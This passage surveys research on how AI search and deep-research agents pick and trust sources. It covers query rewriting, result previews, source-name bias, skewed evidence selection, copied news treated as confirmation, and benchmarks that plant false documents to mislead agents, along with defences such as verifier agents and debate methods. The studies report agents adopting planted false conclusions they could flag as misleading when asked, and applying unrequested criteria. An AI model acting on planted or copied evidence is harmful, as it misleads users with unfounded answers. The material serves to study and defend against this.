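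All these routers depend on a description of what each source is good for, which an agent might learn through use. Fu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowledge Access to Source Learning*, studied a narrower problem, in which an agent works repeatedly with one source, such as a code repository, and takes notes on it. The agent first reads the source and writes an entry for each main subject. It then looks for gaps in the entries, rereads the relevant parts of the source and connects related subjects. After that, it attempts practice tasks with known answers. If it fails because an entry lacks something, it rewrites the entry from the source instead of storing the answer. When a new task arrives, the agent receives these notes along with freshly retrieved passages.

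This method scored highest in 13 of 15 benchmark-model combinations, beating a retrieval baseline by up to 22.6 points. For the software company, such notes might record that the corpus keeps old policies and that only their dates distinguish them from current ones. But the experiments didn't involve choosing among sources. The method also treats its source as the authority on facts, so it wouldn't detect an unreliable one.

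### Turning a question into queries

Suppose that, partway through a conversation about annual plans, the customer writes "Has the refund period changed since last year?" A vanilla system would search with those words, which don't include "annual". An agent might produce these queries instead:

| Step | Query |
| --- | --- |
| Rewrite the message | annual plan refund period change since 2025 |
| Split it in two | annual plan refund period 2026 |
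| | annual plan refund period 2025 |
| Refine after reading a result | annual plan refund policy before March 2026 |

Rewriting takes "annual plan" from the conversation and turns "last year" into 2025, because a policy page is more likely to contain a date than "last year". Splitting the question helps because there may be no page that describes the change. With a query for each year, the old and current policies don't have to share the same five places in the results. The refined query uses the current policy's effective date, March 2026, which the agent has just found. A fixed pipeline can rewrite and split a question, but it needs a loop to use what it finds in the next query.

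Rewriting or splitting a query can also make the results worse. If a rewriter drops "annual", the search brings back the monthly-plan pages. Splitting a question can lose a condition that connects its parts. If a customer asks which plan has both a 30-day refund period and phone support, separate searches may find a different plan for each, and the agent still has to check whether any plan has both.

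*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how commercial assistants write search queries, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the assistants' queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People usually type two to four words into a search engine. The assistants' first queries mostly used words from the conversation. Later queries took more from earlier results and became more specific, adding exact dates, places and names.

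The study found no dominant search strategy among the products. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time. When Amani and colleagues ran models from the same companies through their APIs, only the OpenAI model still sent several at once, so the way a product sends queries probably depends on its instructions as well as its model. Sending queries together saves time, but an agent that waits for each result can use it in the next query.

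### Previewing results before reading them

Most systems that search repeatedly still read the results in rank order, taking the top three or ten each time. That order doesn't reflect what the agent has already read. For example, after the agent has found the current refund policy, it needs last year's policy, which ranks eighth, and a second copy of the current one is useless however high it ranks.

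*SEEDS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates finding a document from reading it. After each query, the agent receives short previews of ten candidates. On a local corpus, each preview is about 60 tokens long and contains the document's title and the passage that shares the most keywords with the query. On the web, it is the search engine's title and snippet. The agent uses the previews and its reasoning so far to pick any of the ten, or none. The program then gives the agent the full text of the chosen documents, and the agent continues. The method uses prompting and needs no extra training.

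Liu and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025. They added it to two kinds of agent: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and Search-o1, which also reasons separately about the documents it retrieves. These are the averages on the six benchmarks that used Wikipedia:

| System | Correct answers (%) | Documents read in full per question |
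| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct, top three results | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| ReAct, top ten results | 35.3 | 14.9 |
| ReAct, model chooses how many of the top results | 36.9 | 7.7 |
| ReAct with previews | 41.6 | 3.1 |
| Search-o1 | 42.5 | 30.2 |
| Search-o1 with previews | 43.3 | 12.6 |

When the model chose how many results to read without seeing previews, it had little information to go on and did slightly worse than when it always read three. Adding previews raised the score by 4.7 points over that version but also let the model skip higher-ranked results, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. ReAct skipped results often enough that it would have missed about 44% of the documents it chose with previews if it had read the same number from the top of the ranking.

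On the other three benchmarks, which have harder questions and use the live web, previews raised Search-o1's average accuracy from 9.3% to 11.8% and cut the pages it read per question by about 70%, from 27.8 to 8.3.

How much text previews save depends on the length of the documents. On Wikipedia, ReAct read 528 tokens of full passages per question with previews, compared with 1,267 when it chose how many passages to read. But that count appears to leave out the previews themselves, which add about 1,200 tokens (ten previews of 60 tokens in each of two searches). On these short passages, ReAct may therefore have read more text in total. Search-o1 read about 2,900 fewer tokens of passages and about 1,800 tokens of previews, a net saving of about 1,100. Previews are much more useful on the web, where pages can be very long and the search engine already supplies snippets.

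The gain in accuracy nearly disappeared when Search-o1 used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Previews changed its score by −1.4, +1.0 and +1.2 points on three Wikipedia benchmarks and left it at 45.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. With previews, the agent still read 52% to 61% fewer documents on the Wikipedia benchmarks and 44% fewer web pages on the exam. Perhaps a stronger model is better at ignoring irrelevant text, so previews mainly reduce how much it reads.

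Previews also helped the agent avoid distractions. When Liu and colleagues replaced 80% of the candidates that didn't contain the answer with others on the same topic, the agent chose fewer than 8% of the replacements, and its accuracy rose slightly. The replacements were unhelpful, but the researchers hadn't made them false. The agent would have good reason to open last year's refund policy if the preview showed its heading, "Our current refund policy", and the sentence about 30 days, but left out the date at the bottom of the page.

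### Which sources agents prefer

The search engine narrows the choice before an agent compares any results. Amani and colleagues found that the engines behind the four assistants returned an average of 5 to 14 pages per query and drew heavily on a few sites. Ten sites supplied 21% of all ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube dominated both lists but were absent from Claude's results, while Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, was prominent only in DeepSeek's. Differences in what each product's users asked may explain part of this, but the preferred sites also differed when the researchers sent all the models the same 1,000 prompts.

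The assistants then cited pages from more popular sites than the results as a whole. Amani and colleagues call these sites more authoritative, but they used the Tranco ranking, which measures popularity. A specialist's blog may be the best source on a subject and still rank far below a general news site.

Anthropic's early research agents chose content farms over academic PDFs and personal blogs, according to passages that Willison quotes. Anthropic reports that adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped resolve the problem. In its published prompts, it warns subagents about news aggregators and pages that present speculation as fact. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agents chose poor sources before or after the change, so the size of the improvement is unknown. For testing such agents, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a separate check that the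 sources are authoritative and weren't simply the first ones retrieved.

An agent can also favour a site because of its name. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models on 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers. A language model read each result without its source name and judged which of the user's requirements it met. The researchers then compared results from different sites that met the same requirements. They also showed the models each list of results in every rotation, so each result appeared once in every position.

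All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others, and these were mostly the same sites across models. For example, ten models favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh quality. Song and colleagues looked at cases where a model chose only one of two results, and one result met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse one 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse one 2% of the time.

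Factors missing from the requirements, such as reliable delivery, might justify a site's advantage. Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the name by swapping the displayed site names within pairs of results, leaving the titles and text unchanged. Depending on the model, a product was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be selected with a favoured site's name than with an avoided one's. For academic papers, the case closest to choosing evidence, the difference was 9 to 21 points.

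Training can create such preferences. Song and colleagues trained three small models to pick the better of two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models learned to use its name as a shortcut for quality, and later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. They showed no preference when the shop had the better product in half the training pairs.

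The shortcut has more influence when information is missing. Some agents justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When both products listed the same suitable price, all five models tested were 3 to 28 points less likely to pick the favoured shop's product. Telling the models that the shop was unrelated to the price made almost no difference. Telling them that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this only counters one assumption with another, and the designer has to know which shop the model avoids. An agent that chooses documents from short previews may have the same problem, since previews often lack the details that would otherwise count for more than the site's name.

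### Do a user's priorities change the sources?

A user's priorities might affect which sources an agent consults. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, asked two agents, built on GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses. They used three versions of the prompt, one requesting special attention to long-term growth, one requesting special attention to resilience, and one giving no priority. Each agent answered each version six times, for 36 runs in total.

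Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it, but neither agent returned or cited detectably different sources for different priorities. Only the Claude agent's search wording differed detectably with the priority. Pairs of its runs shared an average of 41% of their search words when they had the same priority and 33% when they had different ones.

This result means something different for each agent. The OpenAI agent relied on nearly the same documents every time. Nine sources, mostly company filings, appeared under all three versions of the prompt and made up 94% of its citations. The Claude agent cited 391 sources in 18 reports, and two reports shared only 5% of their sources on average. Its sources varied so much between runs of the same prompt that six runs of each version could easily miss an effect of the priority. The OpenAI agent also opened documents and searched within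 them, while the Claude agent wrote its reports from the search results without opening a page.

The reports differed more in how they judged the companies. Four OpenAI reports with the growth priority ranked Microsoft higher after weighing growth against risk or predictability. Two Claude reports with the same priority ranked Alphabet higher because it was growing faster. In four Claude runs with the resilience priority, credit ratings appeared in the queries, the citations and the final comparison, although the user hadn't mentioned them. Sharma and Suchdev suggest letting users see and change such criteria. The study covers one task on one day, but it shows that agents can apply different standards to the same request, and that a reader who checks only the citations wouldn't notice.

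### Accurate citations, unrepresentative evidence

Suppose someone asks a research agent whether cities should ban cars from their centres, and ten articles are available, five for and five against. The agent first opens one about cleaner air. It then searches for "car ban air quality benefits", opens two more articles in favour, and stops. Its report describes all three correctly and cites the right one for each claim, so it passes a support check, which doesn't cover the seven articles the agent never opened. But a reader would think all the evidence favoured a ban.

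Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this kind of error in *Search Shapes Conclusions* by scoring each document in a fixed pool from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The car-ban pool averages 0, but the three articles the agent read average 1. The gap can arise from exposure (which documents appear in the search results), selection (which documents the agent reads) or stopping (when it stops searching).

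To study exposure, Xiao and colleagues ran a public deep research agent on 36 debatable claims and changed only the order of the documents, putting either the supporting or the opposing ones first. They ran each claim three times in each order, for 216 searches in 108 pairs. Both searches in a pair started with the same query and random numbers, so any later difference came from the order.

After two documents, reversing the order changed the average score of what the agent had read by 0.58 on the scale from −1 to 1. It also affected the agent's own decisions. By the fourth search, 64% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had read a different sequence of documents. This is a stress test, since ordinary search engines don't sort pages by the side they take. The average score also differed from the pool's by 0.57, but much of that would be expected from so small a sample, since two documents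 drawn at random from an evenly split pool would differ by about 0.5 on average.

To separate selection from stopping, Xiao and colleagues ran a different experiment with 4,800 searches on questions from medical reviews. Either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and the search ended either when the agent decided or after ten rounds. With invented numbers, the average scores of the documents read might be:

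| | Stops after ten rounds | Agent decides when to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of documents | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Agent chooses documents | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Here, the agent's selection shifts the evidence by 0.20, and its decision about when to stop shifts it by 0.05. Together they shift it by 0.30, which is 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects.

In the real experiment, the effect of an agent's choice of documents on a given question was moderately consistent across three repeats, scoring about 0.68 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The effect of stopping scored only about 0.10. The choice of documents therefore seems to affect particular questions in consistent directions, while the effect of stopping varies too much between repeats to attribute to the question.

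Xiao and colleagues also propose a way to correct the average, much as a pollster gives more weight to people whom the survey was unlikely to reach. It first predicts a score for every document in the pool, then adjusts the average prediction using the documents the agent read:

$$\hat\theta=\bar m+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t}\frac{Y_t-m_t}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

*m̄* is the average predicted score for the *N* documents, and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. For the document read in round *t*, *Y<sub>t</sub>* is its actual score, *m<sub>t</sub>* its predicted score and *p<sub>t</sub>* its chance of selection. *s<sub>t</sub>* is the chance that the search reached that round. In a pool of ten, a document with a 40% chance of selection in the first round gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.4) = 0.25, and one with a 5% chance gets a weight of 2. Because a few large weights can make the result unstable, the researchers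 applied only part of the adjustment.

In the 216 searches, this reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.23 and the effect of document order from 0.58 to 0.07. The predictions alone, which ignore what the agent read, had an error of 0.24, and document order didn't affect them. Nearly all the improvement in accuracy therefore came from estimating the unread documents, and the weighting added little in such short searches. On the medical questions, where the documents the agent read were already more representative of the pool, the full method reduced the error by 9%.

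The correction requires a known pool and a recorded chance of selection for every document. A company could arrange both for its own corpus, but nobody has them for the open web. Even with both, the pool's average can be wrong, because a careless article counts as much as a careful one unless someone assigns weights in advance. A deep research agent on the web has to reduce the bias while it searches. Xiao and colleagues point to HypoSearch, which explores alternative directions before committing to one. In the car-ban example, even one query for arguments against the ban would probably have changed the report.

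## Can an agent tell when a source is wrong?

An agent can read documents that cover every side of a question and still reach a wrong answer if it relies on one that is false. For example, last year's refund policy gives an outdated 30-day period. Relevance and sufficiency checks would both pass it, because it is on topic and fully answers how long customers have to get a refund.

Catching the error takes a credibility check. An agent has several possible grounds for one, and each can mislead:

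| Ground | What it might suggest about the 30-day page | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among sources | Five other pages also give 30 days, and only one gives 14 | All five may have copied the old policy |
| Provenance (who published it, and where the information came from) | The company published it on its own site | A trustworthy publisher can leave an old page online |
| Date | The date at the bottom is last year's | Many pages have no date, and a redesign can put a new date on old text |
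| Primary records | The payments database shows no refunds after day 14 | The agent may have no access to the records, or may see too few of them |
| The model's own knowledge | The model may remember 30 days from its training data | The memory may be as old as the page |

In this case the date would probably settle the matter, if the agent sees it. But dates alone are a poor general rule, because a blog post from this morning can repeat a policy from two years ago.

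### Five copies are not five sources

Agreement is persuasive when the sources found out separately. Suppose that a source is *r* times as likely to give a 30-day period if that is the true period as if it isn't. After *n* independent sources give it, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid n\text{ sources})}{P(\text{false}\mid n\text{ sources})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times r^{\,n}$$

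As an invented example, suppose *r* is 3 and the agent starts by giving the 30-day figure a 10% probability. Five independent sources supporting that figure multiply its odds by 243 and raise its probability to 96%. If the five sources are instead a reseller, a price-comparison site and three blogs that all copied the figure from the old policy, together they multiply the odds by only 3, and the probability should rise to 25%.

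*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes a grader for search agents that traces each cited source to its "evidence root", where its information originally came from. The grader counts roots instead of websites. Two articles based on the same press release share a root, but an analysis that adds its own verification has a separate one.

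Copying is common in the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so missed many copies. Copies are also becoming harder to find. When three language models each reworded 200 articles, the detector linked none of the new versions to the originals.

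Metales and colleagues then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. The models judged false claims about invented people, so the reports were almost the only evidence they had. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted a claim 21% of the time after one report and 90% of the time after three identical reprints from different outlets. The smaller Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance.

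A note explaining that the reprints were all one wire story made little difference to phi4 and Llama, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the claims altogether. It mostly answered that they were false, which isn't quite right either, because having only one source doesn't make a claim false. It treated true claims about invented people in nearly the same way. When it could answer "unsure", it did so every time.

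In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of five pages about fictional subjects. In 100 cases, all five pages traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. Seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of these cases. The other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in at most 5%. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of matching claims that rested on independent primary records, so they weren't simply refusing to commit to any claim.

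However, some of the five models were reacting to the admission of guesswork. When every page had the same neutral style and only the citations revealed the shared origin, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 presented most of the claims as established. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 still treated a shared origin very differently from two independent origins.

### One false document among true records

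In these tests, the models received the pages and didn't have to search. *DRNoise* (July 2026) is a benchmark for agents that search for themselves. It runs each of its 100 tasks twice with the same question, true records and search tool. The second run adds only one ordinary-looking document that directly gives a wrong answer.

One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery times, because no single record gives the answer. A second chain of records leads to the same supplier. The added document is a short trade-publication review that names a different supplier.

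The agents could search up to 100 times and received extracts from five documents per search. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows the share of tasks on which an agent switched to the false document's answer, out of those it solved without that document.

| Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) | Switched to the false answer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
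| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Qwen3-32B lost the least accuracy only because it had solved so few tasks to begin with. The effect isn't limited to one agent program, since GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell, from 70% to 22%, in another program, MiroFlow.

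In all 100 runs with the false document, GPT-5.4 retrieved both that document and at least one true record. But it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete chain of records in only 16 runs instead of 45.

*DRNoise* includes a simple model of how stopping early can do this. Suppose that refuting the false document takes *m* more searches, and that before each one the agent has a probability *s* of stopping and accepting the document. Its chance of giving the false answer is then

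$$P(\text{false answer})=1-(1-s)^m$$

With *s* = 0.3 and *m* = 4, that is 76%, even if the agent would always answer correctly once it had the refutation. A larger search budget can't help an agent that has already stopped. These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't estimate *s* or *m* for real agents.

Another test supports this explanation. When GPT-5.4 received all the records for each task at once and didn't need to search, it answered all 100 tasks correctly without the false document and 91 with it. But stopping early doesn't explain every wrong answer. In two of the three runs that the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

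Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added eight reworded versions of a false claim to Wikipedia and left the page with the true answer in place. Search agents then abandoned 58% to 73% of the answers they had previously got right. The three agents examined in detail gave the false answer on 25% to 34% of the questions where they still found the true page, and on 70% to 85% of those where they didn't. Some of that difference may arise because the true page is easier to find for easier questions.

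The false document's apparent source had some influence. Of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 84% when the document was a trade review and on 83% when it was an official audit report. It still changed 54% of its answers when the document was an anonymous, hedged forum post.

*DRNoise* deliberately makes agents work out the true answer from several records while a false one can be read in a single sentence. In the main test, the direct summary is always wrong. In ordinary research, a trade publication's summary is probably right most of the time, and accepting it saves a lot of searching. An agent that ignored all summaries would do well on this benchmark but waste a lot of effort elsewhere. When the researchers replaced one chain of records with a document that gave the true answer directly, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 12% (in the single run used for comparison) to 63%,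 with the false document still present. The large drops in accuracy therefore come from a hard case and don't estimate how often agents go wrong on the web.

### False conclusions in long reports

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) studied long reports instead of short answers. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers' program, MisKnow-Agent, chose a specific false conclusion and wrote documents that supported it. It varied the documents' style and the publisher's apparent authority but kept the conclusion the same. After filtering, 5,933 documents remained. The researchers placed them in closed test collections and published none on the web.

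They tested two open-source deep research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own. Mentioning or refuting it didn't count. These are the averages for the six combinations:

| What varied | Reports that adopted the false conclusion (%) |
| --- | --- |
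| Number of false documents: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 54.7, 59.5, 61.0, 60.3, 58.3 |
| Publisher's authority: high, medium, low | 61.0, 57.7, 46.2 |
| Style: paper, blog, news article, post | 61.0, 53.0, 44.0, 37.5 |
| Place in the search results: top, spread out, bottom | 66.2, 65.5, 64.5 |
| First appearance: first search, later searches, just before writing | 40.5, 44.2, 85.5 |

The first document did nearly all the damage, and further ones added at most about six points. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, each increase in the number of copies made results worse. Perhaps one document was already enough to mislead these agents, or perhaps the extra documents displaced less of the true evidence than the copies did.

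Whether a false document looked like a research paper mattered more than whether it came from a prestigious institution. Its rank in the search results hardly mattered, presumably because the agents used the whole list, but the test doesn't cover documents ranked too low to appear. Timing had the largest effect. An agent that finds a false document early may find contrary evidence later, but it has no time to do so if it finds the document just before it starts writing.

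Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It was much more sensitive to authority, with rates of 54% for high-authority publishers, 46% for medium and 8% for low. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent might reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a page it finds, so these rates may not apply when Gemini Deep Research searches the web.

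The same models could recognise the documents as misleading when asked. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with a search tool, all classified it as misleading. The three models that ran DeerFlow and WebThinker were among those five. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, for example, had classified every one of these documents as misleading, but when it ran WebThinker with the same documents in the collection, 60% of the reports adopted the false conclusion.

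The verifiers' record is perfect partly because the program revised and retested any document that a verifier had accepted. The study also doesn't report how many true documents the verifiers would have rejected, and a model that calls every document misleading would have passed. But these limits don't explain why a model would reject a document in one setting and rely on it in another.

A likely reason is that a verifier answers one question about one document, whereas a research agent has to produce a report, and no step requires it to decide whether each document is true. A claim can also lose its connection to its source once it is in the agent's notes. In the WebThinker runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, the agent saved false evidence to its memory early on, and that evidence reappeared when it wrote the report.

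Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o about 100 weakly sourced claims, and it judged 97 correctly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict as a label reduced that number to 3.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A document can also conflict with the model's parametric knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory versions of a fact in the training data left the model uncertain.

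Both a model's memory and a retrieved source can be wrong. A model relies too much on the source if it would otherwise answer correctly that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but repeats a page that claims it does. It makes the opposite error if it names a former prime minister despite retrieving a correct page about the new one. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models tend to rely on memory for well-known facts and on the document when they are less confident. This is often sensible, but a model can be very confident in an answer that is out of date.

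Metales and colleagues measured how often models accept false claims and how often they reject legitimate updates. They showed models three differently worded reports of either a false claim about a known fact or a legitimate update to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the updates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 51% and 53%. If either model accepted reports more readily, it would reject fewer updates but accept more false claims. Reducing both errors requires evidence that distinguishes false claims from updates, such as a primary record.

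Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tried to make the conflict explicit. Their prompt has the model state the answer that the document implies and the answer from its own knowledge, compare the two, identify the claim that causes any conflict, and then decide. They tested it on 2,250 questions with documents that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered to mislead. These are Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores:

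| Method | All alterations (%) | Swapped names (%) | Changed dates or times (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No document | 44.7 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary RAG | 63.0 | 58.4 | 68.8 |
| Told to override the document if it conflicts with established facts | 73.5 | 79.3 | 70.0 |
| Step-by-step comparison | 78.1 | 88.0 | 71.3 |

Much of the gain came from a simple instruction. The full procedure helped most with swapped names, where the model could notice that the wrong person or place had appeared. For changed dates and times, as in the superseded refund page, the gain over ordinary RAG was within the margin of error. With three Claude models, the procedure added only two to five points to scores already between 76% and 79%. Chen and colleagues suggest that documents altered by Gemini may be less misleading to models from another family.

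None of this helps with facts that the model never learned, such as the company's refund terms.

### Checks before and after the research

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences with DeerFlow. In the first, they instructed the agent before it began its research to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent reliable sources supported it. In the second, another agent searched for evidence on each important claim in the finished report and corrected, qualified or removed any that failed this check.

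Without a defence, 60–76% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction alone lowered the range to 37–57%, the second agent alone lowered it to 20–58%, and using both gave a range of 15–62%. The combination worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but for Intern-S1-Pro it was slightly worse (62%) than either defence alone (57% and 58%). The second agent searches the same collection as the first, so it can find the false documents again and treat them as confirmation.

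Specific instructions can help much more than a general reminder to verify the answer. In *DRNoise*, a general reminder raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 28%. Warning it that summaries might be wrong, and telling it to prefer the underlying records, raised accuracy to 67%. Requiring at least two such records before answering gave 64%. However, the more specific instructions describe the exact kind of false document used in the benchmark, and a designer seldom knows in advance what form false documents will take.

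Both studies mainly measure how often the agent avoids the false answer. Neither shows how many true claims a suspicious agent would qualify or delete, which affects how useful its report is.

### Agents that debate the documents

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces MADAM-RAG, a method that gives each document to a separate agent. Each agent first answers from its document alone, so a claim that appears in many documents can't outweigh a claim that appears in one. An aggregator model then compares the answers and writes a summary with reasons. The agents read the summary and can defend or revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

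The aggregator can keep two answers when both are right. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, it should report the different birth years of the basketball player and the professor of the same name, and drop a false third year. For the refund question, one agent would argue for 30 days and another for 14. If both pages are dated, the aggregator could work out that the policy had changed.

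The debate raised scores by 16 to 19 points, compared with putting all the documents in one prompt, on a set of questions with subtly false documents. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. On the researchers' own test, which mixes ambiguity, false documents and irrelevant ones, the gains were only two to six points, and the best score was 34.4%. Accuracy still fell as the researchers added more false documents. The models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably score higher with or without a debate.

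Yang and colleagues later tested MADAM-RAG in their search experiment, using a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With one copy of a false claim in the corpus, 42% of correct answers switched without MADAM-RAG and 7% switched with it. With eight copies, the shares were 59% and 48%. MADAM-RAG also declined to answer 76% of the questions when the corpus contained no false copies, which makes it hard to use. Wang and colleagues had given their agents a fixed set of documents, but when an agent has to search, eight copies can fill the results and keep the true page out of the debate.

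A system can remove copied reports before the model judges a claim. Metales and colleagues tested this on real news articles with inserted claims, showing the model only one report from each group of detected copies. Without this step, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the copies were plain, 14% when they were reworded, and 34% when the reworded copies also contained invented details. The method also can't detect outlets that agree to publish the same falsehood without copying each other.

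Another remedy is to train the agent to keep searching. Yang and colleagues' method, EchoSpec, trains it on corpora in which copies of true and false claims have the same wording, so neither the style nor the number of copies reveals which claim is true. With eight false copies, the trained 7B agent changed its answer on 29% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, about half the rate of the untrained agent. Although it resisted false claims much better, it was still poor at finding the answer, reaching the true page on only 26% of questions and answering 17% correctly.

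### Keeping a record of disagreement

An agent that finds a conflict early in a long search needs to remember that conflict when it writes the answer. *LaunderBench* suggests that an explicit record works well for this. When four cheaper OpenAI models received a short briefing with a correct verdict on where the claim came from, they presented none of 400 weakly sourced claims as established and accepted all 384 well-sourced ones. This result depends on the verdict being correct, because the models that write the answer no longer see the pages.

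VeriTrace (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a deep research agent that scores every page for relevance and credibility, each from 1 to 5, and uses both scores to decide what to do next. If the evidence is relevant and credible, the agent continues with the same kind of source. If it is relevant but not credible, the agent looks for an authoritative source to check it against. When a new finding contradicts an earlier one, the agent keeps both and adds the conflict to a list. If conflicts accumulate, it can revise its plan for the whole question.

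An agent that concentrates its checks on weak-looking sources can miss errors in sources that seem reliable. In the refund example, VeriTrace could store the 30-day and 14-day policies as a contradiction and search for their dates, but only if it had already found the 14-day page. The superseded 30-day page comes from the company's own site and answers the question, so it would probably score well on both scales, and the agent would have no reason to check it. The false papers from prestigious institutions in Zhu and colleagues' study might go unchecked for the same reason.

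The tests of VeriTrace measured the quality of its reports. On DeepResearch Bench, where 50 means a report is as good as an expert's, VeriTrace scored 52.6 with Qwen3.5-27B. WebWeaver, the best of three rival agents using the same model, scored 50.8. Without the page scores and the search strategies based on them, VeriTrace made 22% more searches and scored about two points lower. Its score also fell by about two points when it simply accumulated text instead of sorting new findings, including contradictions.

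Zhao and colleagues didn't plant false documents in these tests, so the results don't show how often the system would reject one. They write that source scores and records of disagreement reduce the risk from unreliable pages but don't remove it. They recommend that people check the reports before using them in medicine, law or finance.

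## Does the answer say what its sources say?

An answer can be wrong even when all its sources are right, because the model may misstate a source or cite one that doesn't contain the claim. A support check compares each statement with its cited source to look for these errors, but it can't detect false information that the answer reports accurately from a source.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

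Suppose the refund assistant writes "The refund period for annual plans fell from 30 days to 14 in March 2026" and cites the current policy. The checker first splits the sentence into claims: the old period was 30 days, the new one is 14, and the change took effect in March 2026. It then opens the cited page and judges whether it entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the page must also accept the claim. The current policy entails the 14 days and the date but doesn't include the 30 days. The sentence as a whole would fail, and splitting it shows which part needs another source.

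Self-RAG's support label records a similar judgement while the model is still writing. Most audits check finished answers, and large ones use language models to do this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audited the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. A program rewrote each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with a name. Annotators checked the claims from 100 summaries and found fewer than 2% faulty, but the program had missed about 17% of the facts, so those went unchecked.

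The program gave each claim one of five labels. A claim is "clear" if a cited page states it directly and "vague" if a page supports it only in broader terms. It is "ambiguous" if the cited pages conflict, "incorrect" if a page contradicts it, and "omitted" if no page mentions it. One "incorrect" claim described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

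### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations whose source supports the statement they are attached to. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, define citation recall as the share of claims that their cited sources support, leaving out sentences that don't need a citation. Suppose the assistant gives this four-sentence answer, with the current policy and last year's policy as its sources:

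| Sentence | Page cited | Does that page support it? | Does either page support it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The refund period for annual plans is 14 days. | Current policy | Yes | Yes |
| Last year it was 30 days. | Current policy | No | Yes |
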